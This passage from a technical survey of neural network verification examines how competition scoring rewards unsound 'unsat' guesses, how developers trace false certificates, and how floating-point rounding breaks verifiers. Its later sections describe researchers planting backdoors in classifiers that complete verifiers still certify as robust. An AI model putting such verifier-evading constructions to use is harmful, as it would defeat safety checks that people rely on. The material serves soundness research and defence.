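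In 2021 and 2022 the penalty was 100 points, and the organisers later raised it to 150. For the burden-of-proof rule, ignoring the small bonuses for speed in 2022, the tool needs at least this much confidence to break even:

| Probability q that somebody refutes a false unsat | Penalty of 100 (2022) | Penalty of 150 (2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 93.75% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 37.5% |
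| 0.05 | None | None |

The higher penalty makes little difference when counterexamples are easy to find. It helps more at q = 0.1, but a tool can still gain points on average from answers that are more likely false than true. If q is below 1/16, answering unsat gains points on average even when the tool is certain that a counterexample exists. To require 93.75 percent confidence at q = 0.1, the organisers would need a penalty of 1,590 points. That penalty would also ruin the score of an honest team with one small bug.

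On the hardest instances, q is likely to be low because other tools have trouble finding counterexamples. A tool that guesses sat doesn't benefit from this, because it loses 150 points whenever it can't produce a valid counterexample.

The organisers also limit the penalty by counting a negative benchmark total as 0. SobolBox's −54,170 on safeNLP counted as 0, the same as if it had not taken part. A tool that cannot solve any instance of a benchmark therefore risks nothing in the ranking by guessing unsat on all of them. The penalty can still be severe for a competent tool on a small benchmark. On cersyve, which has 12 instances from control systems, the verifier CORA gave 11 correct answers and one incorrect one, so its total was −40 and its benchmark score was 0.

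A program that always printed "unsat" would have won the vision transformer benchmark in 2025. No tool got credit for a counterexample on any of the 200 instances, so the program would have scored 2,000 raw points. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,250, from 125 unsat answers. The team that proposed the benchmark had used a strong attack beforehand to remove most instances with counterexamples, and it warns that the benchmark may not reveal soundness errors.

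The same program would have failed on most other benchmarks, because it breaks even only if other tools refute at most one in 16 of its answers. On safeNLP, for example, counterexamples exist for more than half the instances. The penalty therefore deters guessing on every instance, but a tool that guesses only on instances where its own attack has failed is much harder to deter.

More instances with known answers would help. Kaulen and colleagues intend to explore using the known answer as the ground truth where one exists, which would raise q to 1 on those instances. If these instances made up a tenth of a benchmark and a tool couldn't tell them apart from the rest, q would average at least 0.1 across the benchmark. The break-even table suggests that this would rule out the worst guesses, but many weak ones would still be worth making.

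### SobolBox

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, is a useful test of this analysis because its developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It treats the network as a black box. It first uses a Sobol sequence to spread sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, then runs an optimiser from the most promising points to find the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds excludes a violation, it answers unsat.

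Suppose the samples on the toy network are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The largest output among them is 0.75, and the optimiser then climbs from there to the true maximum, y = 1, at the edge of the interval, so SobolBox would give the right answer. But if a network has a narrow peak that no sample comes near, the largest output SobolBox finds will be below the true maximum, whereas sound bound propagation can overestimate the maximum but not underestimate it.

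The method works well when the network has few inputs. In 2025, SobolBox solved every instance of two benchmarks, one with two inputs and one with four, without a penalty. On SafeNLP, which has 30 inputs, the search missed many counterexamples that other tools found.

We can estimate p and q for SobolBox on safeNLP if we take the ruling with tolerance as the truth and assume that all its penalties were for unsat answers. Under these assumptions, 413 of its 816 unsat answers were right, so p was about 0.51. The official scoring penalized only 21 of the 403 false answers, so q was about 0.05. This makes (1 − p)q about 0.026, well below 1/16. SobolBox gained 7,950 points from its unsat answers and lost 3,150 in penalties, a net gain of 4,800, even though nearly half of those answers were false. With the tolerance, q rises to 1 and SobolBox has a net loss of 56,320 points on the same answers.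 The official rules therefore rewarded its guesses, though nothing suggests that Das designed the tool to exploit the scoring.

SobolBox's count of incorrect results fell from 437 in 2025 to 2 in 2026. The 437 comes from the scoring with tolerance, while the official count for 2025 was 55. The table covers the regular track in both years.

| SobolBox | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
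|---|---|---|---|
| Sat answers with credit | 317 | 317 | 355 |
| Unsat answers with credit | 1,122 | 740 | 204 |
| Incorrect results | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The official count of 55 is the better comparison, because the 2026 rules also prevent a counterexample that passes only with tolerance from counting against an unsat answer. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the change in scoring. But SobolBox also changed, giving far fewer unsat answers in 2026 even though it took part in 11 benchmarks instead of 9. It gave at most 561 definite answers in the whole track, so it left at least 519 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances undecided. In 2025 it left at most 49 undecided.

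Ladner and colleagues don't explain the drop in errors, but Das's description of the 2026 version of SobolBox suggests plausible reasons. The tool now combines its local optimiser with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate points through the input region together. It also runs an attack around each peak it finds. These searches should turn some false unsat answers into correct sat answers. They also take time, and safeNLP allows only 20 seconds per instance, so some of the missing answers may be timeouts.

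A new search mode in the 2026 version of SobolBox probably removed another group of errors. In 2025 SobolBox received 33 penalties on sat-relu, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks. Half of the benchmark's 100 instances are unsat, yet SobolBox got no credit for an unsat answer. If it had answered unsat 33 times, some of those answers would almost certainly have been correct, so the penalties were probably for invalid counterexamples. The networks in this benchmark reject any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1, and an ordinary optimiser can easily stop at 0.999999. For problems with binary inputs and outputs, the new mode tries rounded values instead, and it never answers unsat.

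SobolBox therefore seems to have become more cautious and better at finding counterexamples. But its remaining unsat answers are based on a search that found no violation. They aren't proofs, even if the tool receives few penalties, so someone who needs a guarantee should treat them as unknown.

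## Finding the fault behind a false certificate

A valid counterexample proves that an unsat answer is wrong, but to fix the verifier, its developers still have to find the faulty step, possibly among millions of computed bounds. To help locate it, they can run the network on the counterexample, which gives the true value of every neuron, and compare these values with the verifier's bounds.

### Following the counterexample through the bounds

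The toy verifier that drops the constant terms from its upper lines returns unsat for the query of whether y can reach 0.9, but x = 1 is a counterexample. The table shows the values in the network when x = 1.

| Quantity | True value | Verifier's upper bound at x = 1 | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Value entering h₁ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Value entering h₂ | −1 | −1 | Yes |
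| h₁ | 1 | 0.5x = 0.5 | No |
| h₂ | 0 | −0.5x = −0.5 | No |
| y | 1 | 0 | No |

The bound on h₁ is the first to fail. Everything the verifier used to compute it was correct for this input, so the mistake must be in the rule that produced the line 0.5x. The same rule makes the bound on h₂ fail, and both errors carry over into the bound on y.

In any network, a verification step is unsound if the true values satisfy every bound that goes into it but violate one that comes out. A counterexample satisfies the correct input limits and violates any output bound that rules it out, so at least one step between input and output must be unsound.

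If the counterexample lies outside the input bounds the verifier started from, the verifier probably misread the specification. If every bound holds for the counterexample, including those on the output, the fault must be in the final decision. The mishandled alternatives that Troxell and colleagues found would probably show up in this second way.

The developers should record the lines as well as the numerical ranges, because comparing only the ranges would miss this error. Between −1 and 1, the faulty line for h₂ has a maximum of 0.5, and the true value of 0 is below that. The developers should also ignore an excess in the seventh digit at first, since it may only be rounding.

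### Finding the right subproblem

Branch and bound complicates the comparison because each bound applies only to one part of the problem. Suppose a correct verifier splits the toy network on the sign of x and records h₁ = 0 on the negative part. A developer who compares this with h₁ = 1 at x = 1 would see a fault that doesn't exist.

The developer therefore has to follow the counterexample through the splits, each time taking the side whose condition it satisfies, and find out what the verifier did with the last part on that path:

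- If the verifier closed the part because its bounds ruled out a violation, one of those bounds must be wrong, and the comparison above will find it.
- If the verifier declared the part empty, the counterexample proves that it isn't. The error is in the split conditions or in the test for emptiness.
- If the verifier never created the part, or dropped it, all the recorded bounds may be correct.
- If the part was still waiting when the verifier answered unsat, the verifier stopped too early.

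The damaged verifiers of Zhou and colleagues show that this kind of check can be much more sensitive than looking at the final answers. When the researchers shrank the input region, false certificates appeared only at a shrinkage of 26 percent or more. But these networks contain planted counterexamples, which the researchers created through training and which ordinary attacks don't find. They shift every input by at least 98 percent of the permitted amount, so a shrinkage of just over 2 percent leaves the counterexample outside the region that the verifier analysed. Comparing the counterexample with the verifier's own input limits would then reveal the fault. The original, unshifted input would be useless for this test because it always satisfies the bounds, which the researchers pulled towards its values.

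The other experiment, in which they discarded a fraction β of the new subproblems, is consistent with the same explanation. Each split creates two subproblems, of which 2(1 − β) survive on average. The number of open subproblems therefore stops growing at β = 0.5 even if the verifier proves nothing, and at a somewhat lower β if it proves some of them. This fits the observed thresholds of 38 to 45 percent. The verifiers presumably returned unsat because they had run out of subproblems.

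They would often have lost the subproblem with the counterexample at much smaller values of β. If β = 0.1 and the path to that subproblem has ten splits, it survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A log of discarded subproblems would show the loss even if the run ended in a timeout.

### Testing bounds without a counterexample

Developers can make the same comparison without a counterexample, because any allowed input can reveal an incorrect bound. This works even if the final answer is correct, as with x = 1 and the toy verifier's claim that y ≤ 0.

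Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui developed a test of this kind in *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026). Sui's verifier ACT includes this test. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the results are consistent with the bounds it has computed.

Sampling works best for large faults. Suppose the toy verifier uses a constant of 0.4 in its upper lines instead of the correct 0.5. It then claims that y ≤ 0.8, which is false only for points beyond 0.8 in either direction, a fifth of the interval. Ten random points would all miss the fault with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. For networks with more inputs, the chance of a miss can be far higher. Zhou and colleagues placed the counterexamples for some networks with 25 inputs so close to a corner of the allowed region that a random point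 has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁰ of landing in the same corner. Faulty bounds may fail over a much wider area, but a known counterexample is still the better test point because at least one error must show up there.

ACT's own results in VNN-COMP 2026 are a good reason to apply the test. It received credit for unsat answers on all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, received credit for 123. Marabou's unsound result in 2023 had looked much the same. ACT may have a better method for these networks, and nobody submitted a counterexample. But it received 7 penalties on the 72 instances of the dist-shift benchmark, though the counts don't show whether these were for false certificates or invalid witnesses. If sampled inputs violated ACT's bounds on the transformers, that would prove its reasoning unsound, but finding no violations would be only weak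 evidence in its favour.

Developers can also check a bounding rule by itself, without any network. The faulty toy rule claims that

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · z

whenever z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A solver can look for numbers that break the rule, and l = −1, u = 1, z = 1 will do, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5.

*ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing such rules and an automatic check of their soundness. To test the check, the researchers planted random bugs in existing rules, such as changing a plus to a minus, a maximum to a minimum, or a lower bound to an upper bound. The check detected the unsoundness for every network operation they tried, usually in less than a second for the basic ones. For more complex operations, finding a bug always took less time than verifying the correct rule, because a single counterexample refutes a rule.

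*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a similar procedure. When a proof of soundness fails, it returns values that developers can translate into a concrete network on which the rule breaks. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a system that generates rules automatically and tries to repair the unsound ones. It uses counterexamples to measure how far a candidate rule is from being sound.

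These methods are more thorough than sampling because they cover every case within the limits of the check. But they check the rule as written. If a verifier's code departs from that rule, its developers still need to test the bounds the code computes.

### Shrinking the failing case

A developer may know which layer is at fault and still struggle to debug it on a network with hundreds of neurons. Delta debugging, a standard remedy in software engineering, repeatedly simplifies an input that triggers a bug and keeps each change only if the bug persists. Elsaleh and Katz built DelBugV to do this for verifiers. It simplifies the network, leaves the specification unchanged, and uses a second verifier as a reference.

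DelBugV has three ways to simplify a network, all of them guided by a counterexample from one of the two verifiers:

1. It removes the ReLUs from a layer. A neuron that is active on the counterexample passes its value straight through from then on, and an inactive one always outputs zero. The layer is now linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one.
2. It does the same for a convolutional layer, after rewriting it as an ordinary fully connected layer.
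3. It merges two neurons of the same layer. If only one of them is active, DelBugV deletes the other. If both are active, the new neuron gets their average incoming weights and an adjusted outgoing weight.

In Elsaleh and Katz's example, two neurons have the values 4 and 2 and the outgoing weights 0.25 and 2, so together they contribute 0.25 · 4 + 2 · 2 = 5 to the output. The merged neuron has the value 3 and, with an outgoing weight of 5/3, also contributes 5.

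On the toy network with x = 1, h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, so removing both ReLUs leaves y = x. The faulty verifier handles this network correctly because its mistake only affects unstable ReLUs, so DelBugV would undo the change. It would then try deleting h₂, which leaves y = ReLU(x). The faulty verifier computes the bound y ≤ 0.5x, which is at most 0.5, and again wrongly answers unsat when asked whether y can reach 0.9. DelBugV would therefore keep this change, leaving a single hidden neuron. The rejected change is also informative, because it shows that removing the ReLUs removes the bug.

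DelBugV treats the bug as still present after a simplification if the faulty verifier returns sat with an invalid counterexample, or if the faulty and reference verifiers both give definite answers and disagree. Otherwise, for instance if one of them times out, it tries a different simplification. A disagreement alone doesn't show which verifier is wrong, so after some simplifications the faulty verifier could be right and the reference verifier wrong. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each simplification is local, and they suggest using several reference verifiers that must all agree.

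For a false certificate, replaying the counterexample would be a simpler safeguard than using a reference verifier. The three simplifications preserve the network's output on the chosen counterexample, apart from rounding, so if a developer uses the same valid counterexample throughout, every unsat answer to a simplified instance must be false. Elsaleh and Katz offer a mode without a reference verifier, but only for tools that return invalid counterexamples.

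DelBugV removed an average of 96.8 percent of the neurons in a test on 13 disagreements from VNN-COMP 2021 involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. Eleven of the networks came from the ACAS Xu family and shrank from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13, while the largest network shrank from 9,326 to 12. Removing ReLUs accounted for about two thirds of the reduction. In a separate test on five cases, the order in which DelBugV merged neurons hardly affected the final size, but it did affect how many attempted merges failed. With an arbitrary order 37.2 percent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 75.9 percent for the best order.

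Six of the 13 reduced networks had only an input and an output layer, and so no ReLUs. If the original bug still caused the wrong answers on these networks, it cannot have been in the verifier's treatment of ReLUs. The developers could look instead at how the tool reads files, does basic arithmetic or writes out counterexamples. But a simplified network can trigger a different bug from the original one, since DelBugV only checks that some error remains. Elsaleh and Katz don't identify the underlying bugs, so their results show that failing cases can become much smaller, but not how much debugging time this saves.

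### The average-pooling bug

The auto_LiRPA bug is a rare case in which researchers traced false certificates to a specific assumption in the code. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average at each position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves at each step. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal and gave no warning when they weren't.

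In a simplified example that doesn't reproduce auto_LiRPA's code, average pooling runs over a row of five values with a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 3. The windows cover values 1 and 2, then values 4 and 5. A verifier that assumes a stride of 2 uses values 1 and 2, then values 3 and 4. Both strides produce two averages, so the shape of the output doesn't reveal the mistake.

Suppose the first four values are always 0 and the fifth lies between 0 and 1. The second average can then be as high as 0.5, but the verifier's upper bound for it is 0, so the verifier returns unsat when asked whether this average can reach 0.4. If we run the network with the fifth value at 1, all five inputs are within their limits and the first bound violation appears at the pooling layer. If we repeat the test with a stride of 2, the violation disappears, which suggests that the verifier handles the stride incorrectly.

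Zhou and colleagues found the real bug using SoundnessBench, their set of networks with hidden counterexamples. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can split a problem on either the neurons or the inputs. The table shows how many false certificates each combination of verifier and splitting method produced on the average-pooling networks. A fourth average-pooling network had no hidden counterexamples, so it could not reveal an error.

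| Network | Instances with a hidden counterexample | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2, three channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ε = 0.5, one channel | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| ε = 0.5, three channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last network has the same kind of pooling layer, but the verifier issued no false certificates for it. The invalid bounds were presumably still too loose to complete a proof within the 100-second limit. A developer who had tested only this network would have missed the bug.

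Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases with the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the library, and both verifiers adopted the fix. SoundnessBench also exposed false certificates from Marabou, which remain unexplained. Marabou's developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, and a derivation is harder to inspect when part of it happens inside a commercial optimiser.

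### When two verifiers share a library

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on all nine false certificates for the one-channel network when they split on neurons. Under the voting rules of VNN-COMP 2021, a third tool that answered sat on one of these instances would have lost points, even with a valid counterexample in hand.

The results on the instances without planted counterexamples are just as misleading. On the average-pooling networks, both tools reported 75 percent of these instances as verified when splitting on neurons and 70 percent when splitting on inputs, while PyRAT and Marabou verified none. The reported verifications depend on the same faulty bounds, and Zhou and colleagues mark them as likely unsound, though some may be correct. An outsider could easily have concluded that two leading verifiers had confirmed each other's results on problems too hard for the rest.

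Shared code also makes DelBugV less useful. If NeuralSAT had served as the reference for α,β-CROWN on the pooling networks, the two would often have agreed on the wrong answer, leaving DelBugV with no disagreement to preserve. Replaying a counterexample avoids this problem. Because the code was shared, one correction repaired both verifiers, but anyone who cites agreement between tools should first check which libraries they use. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still relied on auto_LiRPA in 2026.

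### Asking the same question about an equivalent network

A developer without a counterexample or an independent second tool can look for contradictions in a single verifier's answers. The developer rewrites the network so that it computes the same function in a different way, then runs the verifier again on the same property. If the two answers conflict, one of them must be wrong.

ReluSplitter, which Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen present in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), rewrites networks in this way. The correct answer stays the same, but the new network can be much harder to verify.

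A small example shows how such a rewrite can expose the dropped constants. Let x run from 0 to 1 and let the network compute y = ReLU(x). The ReLU is stable here, so the faulty toy verifier makes no mistake and correctly answers that y can reach 0.9. Now replace the network with

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5,

which gives the same output for every allowed x. Both ReLUs are now unstable. The verifier bounds the first from above by 0.5(x − 0.5), without the constant, and can bound the second from below by 0. It concludes that y ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, which is at most 0.75, and answers unsat. The contradiction reveals the fault, and x = 1 shows which answer is wrong.

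VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark of 120 instances named after ReluSplitter. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN solved all of them, and the only tool penalized was Agate, whose counterexamples were corrupted. This is mildly reassuring, but the competition compares different tools on the same instance, not one tool's answers on the original and rewritten networks.

The rewrite also has to change the operation that contains the fault. ReluSplitter would probably not have exposed the average-pooling bug, because both versions of the network would contain the same pooling layer. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so a developer could replace the layer with an ordinary linear one. In the example with five values, the second average becomes 0.5 times the fourth value plus 0.5 times the fifth. A verifier that handles linear layers correctly would find the true maximum of 0.5 and contradict its earlier answer.

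## Floating-point errors and the network that actually runs

A rewritten network that is equivalent on paper can still give slightly different outputs when it runs. Computers usually store the numbers in a network in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

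- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The order of these operations doesn't matter in ordinary algebra, but here it determines whether the 1 is lost. With 64-bit numbers, both lines give 1, although the same error occurs once the large number reaches about 10¹⁶.

### True on paper, false on the machine

Suppose we change the toy network to add 100,000,000 to h₁ + h₂ in one layer and subtract it in the next. In exact arithmetic, the output y is still the absolute value of x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the addition rounds to 100,000,000, so y is 0 for every input between −1 and 1.

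If the allowed inputs range from 0.5 to 1, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can correctly prove that the output y is at least 0.5, so it returns unsat when checking whether y can fall to 0.4. But when the network runs in floating point, it outputs 0 on all of these inputs.

A counterexample that is valid in exact arithmetic can also fail in floating point. In exact arithmetic, x = 1 is a counterexample to the claim that y stays below 0.9 over the whole interval. Replaying it in 32-bit arithmetic returns y = 0, so the checker rejects it.

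Few networks contain a detour like this by accident. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when an output is very close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden outputs.

### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a verifier must account for rounding in both its own computation and the network's execution. It can handle either one correctly and still get the other wrong.

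Rounding errors in a verifier's own calculations can make its bounds false, even for a network that runs in exact arithmetic. For example, a verifier that computes an upper bound as (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, although the true value is 1. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap of this kind between verifiers' soundness in theory and their implementation.

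The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The exact sum 100,000,001 lies between the neighbouring 32-bit numbers 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so the verifier uses them as its lower and upper bounds. After the subtraction, the interval is 0 to 8, which contains the true value.

Now suppose the verifier subtracts first. It gets exactly 0, adds 1, and concludes that the result lies between 1 and 1, which is a perfect bound on the exact value. But a network that adds first outputs 0, which is outside the bound because outward rounding accounts only for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic.

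Most of the well-known verifiers assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among them.

### False claims at the edge of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such errors could produce false certificates from a complete verifier. They used MIPVerify, which turns a verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers) and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. Their two networks were small convolutional classifiers, one for handwritten digits from MNIST and one for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

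Jia and Rinard's method relies on borderline images, which exist because the classifier is continuous. If we gradually change a robustly classified image until the network's decision is no longer robust, then just before robustness is lost, the worst output in the allowed region is still on the correct side, but by less than the rounding error. They found such images by reducing the brightness of ordinary ones and running the verifier on each result. They then searched the allowed region around the borderline image for an input that the network misclassified when it was actually run.

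They ran the search on 32 images from each dataset, using five convolution implementations that come with PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 robustness claims they refuted in each case.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
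| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, they refuted the verifier's claim in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82. The weights and the formula were the same in every row for a given dataset, so whether a claim was false depended partly on which routine the user ran.

Jia and Rinard deliberately placed their test images at the edge of robustness, so the figure of 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images. It also doesn't show whether the errors came from rounding in Gurobi, which computed in 64-bit arithmetic, or in the networks, which computed in 32-bit. Some of the robustness claims may have been true of the network computed in exact arithmetic.

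Jia and Rinard reject a small safety margin as a fix, such as verifying that a network tolerates changes of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Their reasons are that nobody has proved how large the solver's errors can get, and that a network's author can scale its scores to make a small error look large.

Loose bounds did help in Jia and Rinard's tests. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the borderline ones, so it made no false claim about them. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they found inputs that contradicted CROWN's robustness claim on all five implementations.

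### A backdoor inside a verified network

A year later, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) produced errors that did not depend on borderline images. They designed a network in which very large numbers cancel and leave a small signal, much like the sum at the start of this section. The running network adds the numbers in an order that preserves the signal, but the solver behind MIPVerify loses it. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with all three solvers they tried (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), for every combination of 500 settings of one parameter and 17 of another.

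They then used this construction to add a backdoor to an existing MNIST classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the network shift its prediction to the next digit. This trigger was well within the permitted change of 0.1 for every test image, so MIPVerify should have reported that 100 percent of the images could be misclassified. It reported 4.38 percent, the same as for the original network.

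This certificate is false in exact arithmetic as well as in floating point, because the backdoor works in both. The error comes entirely from the verifier's own rounding.

Zombori and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on other verifiers:

| Verifier | Result on the network with the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Neurify | "Safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |
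| RefinePoly | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

A fourth tool, ReluVal, could not process this network but answered correctly on a simpler one. The researchers ran the public code without tuning it. They saw infinite and undefined values among Neurify's bounds, so an implementation bug may partly explain its result.

A simple counterexample search would have exposed the backdoor. One standard attack found violations for more than 30 percent of the images and another for more than 90 percent, and anyone could have replayed these on the network to show that the verifier was wrong. But when the researchers made the trigger depend on a pattern of several pixels, both attacks succeeded on fewer than 3 percent of the images, no better than on the original network. The violations that remained hidden resemble the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, except that the researchers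 built them in by hand.

The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by a tiny relative amount, such as one part in a billion. This leaves the classifier's accuracy at 98.11 percent but disrupts the exact cancellation. About half the time, the backdoor then stops working. Otherwise it remains active, but the verifier can detect it, and in one such network MIPVerify found it for 98.3 percent of the test images. The user can repeat this with new random changes, or approve and deploy only the altered network. Zombori and colleagues regard this as an answer to their particular attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

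Both papers tested software from around 2020 that is now outdated, and MIPVerify did not enter VNN-COMP 2026. Their results show that rounding can invalidate a complete verifier's answer, but they don't measure how often today's verifiers go wrong.

### Soundness for which network?

A verifier with perfect outward rounding would have avoided the solver's mistake in the backdoor experiment. Szász and colleagues therefore asked in *No Soundness in the Real World* whether such a verifier can be trusted, and concluded that it can't. They distinguish two kinds of soundness:

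- A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point.
- It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs in floating point, in an environment that may even behave randomly.

They prove that the methods currently used to achieve theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis and its variants, do not guarantee practical soundness. In the earlier example, the bound from 1 to 1 is theoretically sound, but it excludes the output 0 of a network that adds in the other order.

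Szász and colleagues turned this gap into an attack. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment, such as the order or precision of the additions. The sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 can serve as a switch. In exact arithmetic it is always 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0 or 1 depending on the order, and in 64-bit arithmetic it is 1 in any order. A network that misbehaves only when the switch is 0 is harmless in exact arithmetic but harmful on some machines. All the well-known verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

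They argue that a soundness claim has to cover the deployed network and the environment that runs it. This is persuasive for anyone who wants to rely on the result, because nobody deploys the exact network. But it makes the verifier's task much harder. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, counting every possible grouping, and a layer of an image network may add hundreds of numbers. Zombori and colleagues had already noted that parallel hardware may choose a different grouping on each run, in which case the verifier has to cover them all.

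These networks are the work of an attacker who controls the weights. A company that verifies a network it trained itself is in a different position, and Murray's experiments give some idea of how different.

### Ordinary networks and manipulated ones

Murray studied a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a formal correctness proof and computes in exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its calculations. The only remaining gap is that the network itself runs in floating-point arithmetic. The certifier computes an upper bound L on how much the difference between two class scores can change per unit of change in the input. An image passes if the winning class leads every other class by more than L times the permitted change ε. This method tends to overestimate the network's sensitivity, so it might have been conservative enough to compensate for rounding errors.

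Murray searched three ordinary 32-bit networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, for certified inputs with a misclassified neighbour, and stopped after finding 30 for each network. But the permitted changes in these cases were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he searched around the real test images at the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificates.

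Murray then added a large constant to values late in each network and cancelled it in the next layer, as in the toy example. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. This time he refuted 24 of those certificates, as well as 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 percent of that network's certificates). The true numbers of wrong certificates may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

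For an honestly trained 32-bit network, rounding is probably a minor risk compared with the programming errors in the previous section. That is reassuring about the three networks Murray tested, but a certifier that uses exact arithmetic can't distinguish them from the manipulated versions. Anyone who accepts networks from strangers needs a verifier that accounts for rounding in both places.

### What the remedies cost

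Outward rounding is the most established remedy. According to Murray, PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, uses it in its interval arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but its team chose a machine with a GPU for the competition, so the claim may not apply to its answers there. The claim also doesn't specify which executions of the network it covers. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of sound verifiers state what they require of the program that runs the network, because a faster convolution routine or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the guarantee.

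Another approach is to analyse the exact program that will run, operation by operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes tests of general-purpose software verifiers on neural network code, with modest results so far. On 912 problems, ESBMC's best configuration gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. CBMC gave up to 375 correct answers, but in that configuration it also reported 69 violations that didn't exist. PeSCo wrongly declared the property true on 10 to 27 problems, depending on the configuration, so modelling the code does not by itself prevent false certificates. According to Murray, the largest network in this benchmark has 170,000 parameters. A proof about one program covers only that program, so a library update that changes the order of additions may require a new proof.

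A third option is to make mixed-integer programming itself sound. Jia and Rinard considered solvers that compute in exact fractions, but these would probably be too slow, and their results would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They thought it more practical to combine a solver that rounds conservatively with constraints that allow for the network's rounding. The later tool FMIPVerify applies mixed-integer programming to intervals that enclose the floating-point results. Murray notes that its developers evaluated it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks at most about a tenth the size of his.

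Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact sum is a multiple of a known amount. If the rounding error is less than half that amount, the program can remove it by rounding to the nearest multiple. For instance, if the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the computer gets 0.3700002, the correct value is 0.37. The network's results then match the verifier's exactly, but developers have to train the network under this restriction and run it with the extra rounding step.

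### A check that allows for rounding

Murray's own remedy keeps the fast test based on L and subtracts an allowance for rounding. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a competitor, as the running network computes it. The certifier approves the image only if, for every competitor,

m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within ε. Both are needed because L describes the exact network. Switching from the computed lead to the exact lead at the original image can lower the value by up to E₁. Moving to another image in exact arithmetic can lower it by up to L · ε, and switching back to the computed lead there can lower it by up to E₂.

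If m = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the image passes the old test by 0.4. When the test also accounts for errors E₁ = E₂ = 0.1, the image still passes by 0.2. If somebody manipulates the network so that both errors can reach 0.3, the result is −0.2 and the certifier does not certify the image.

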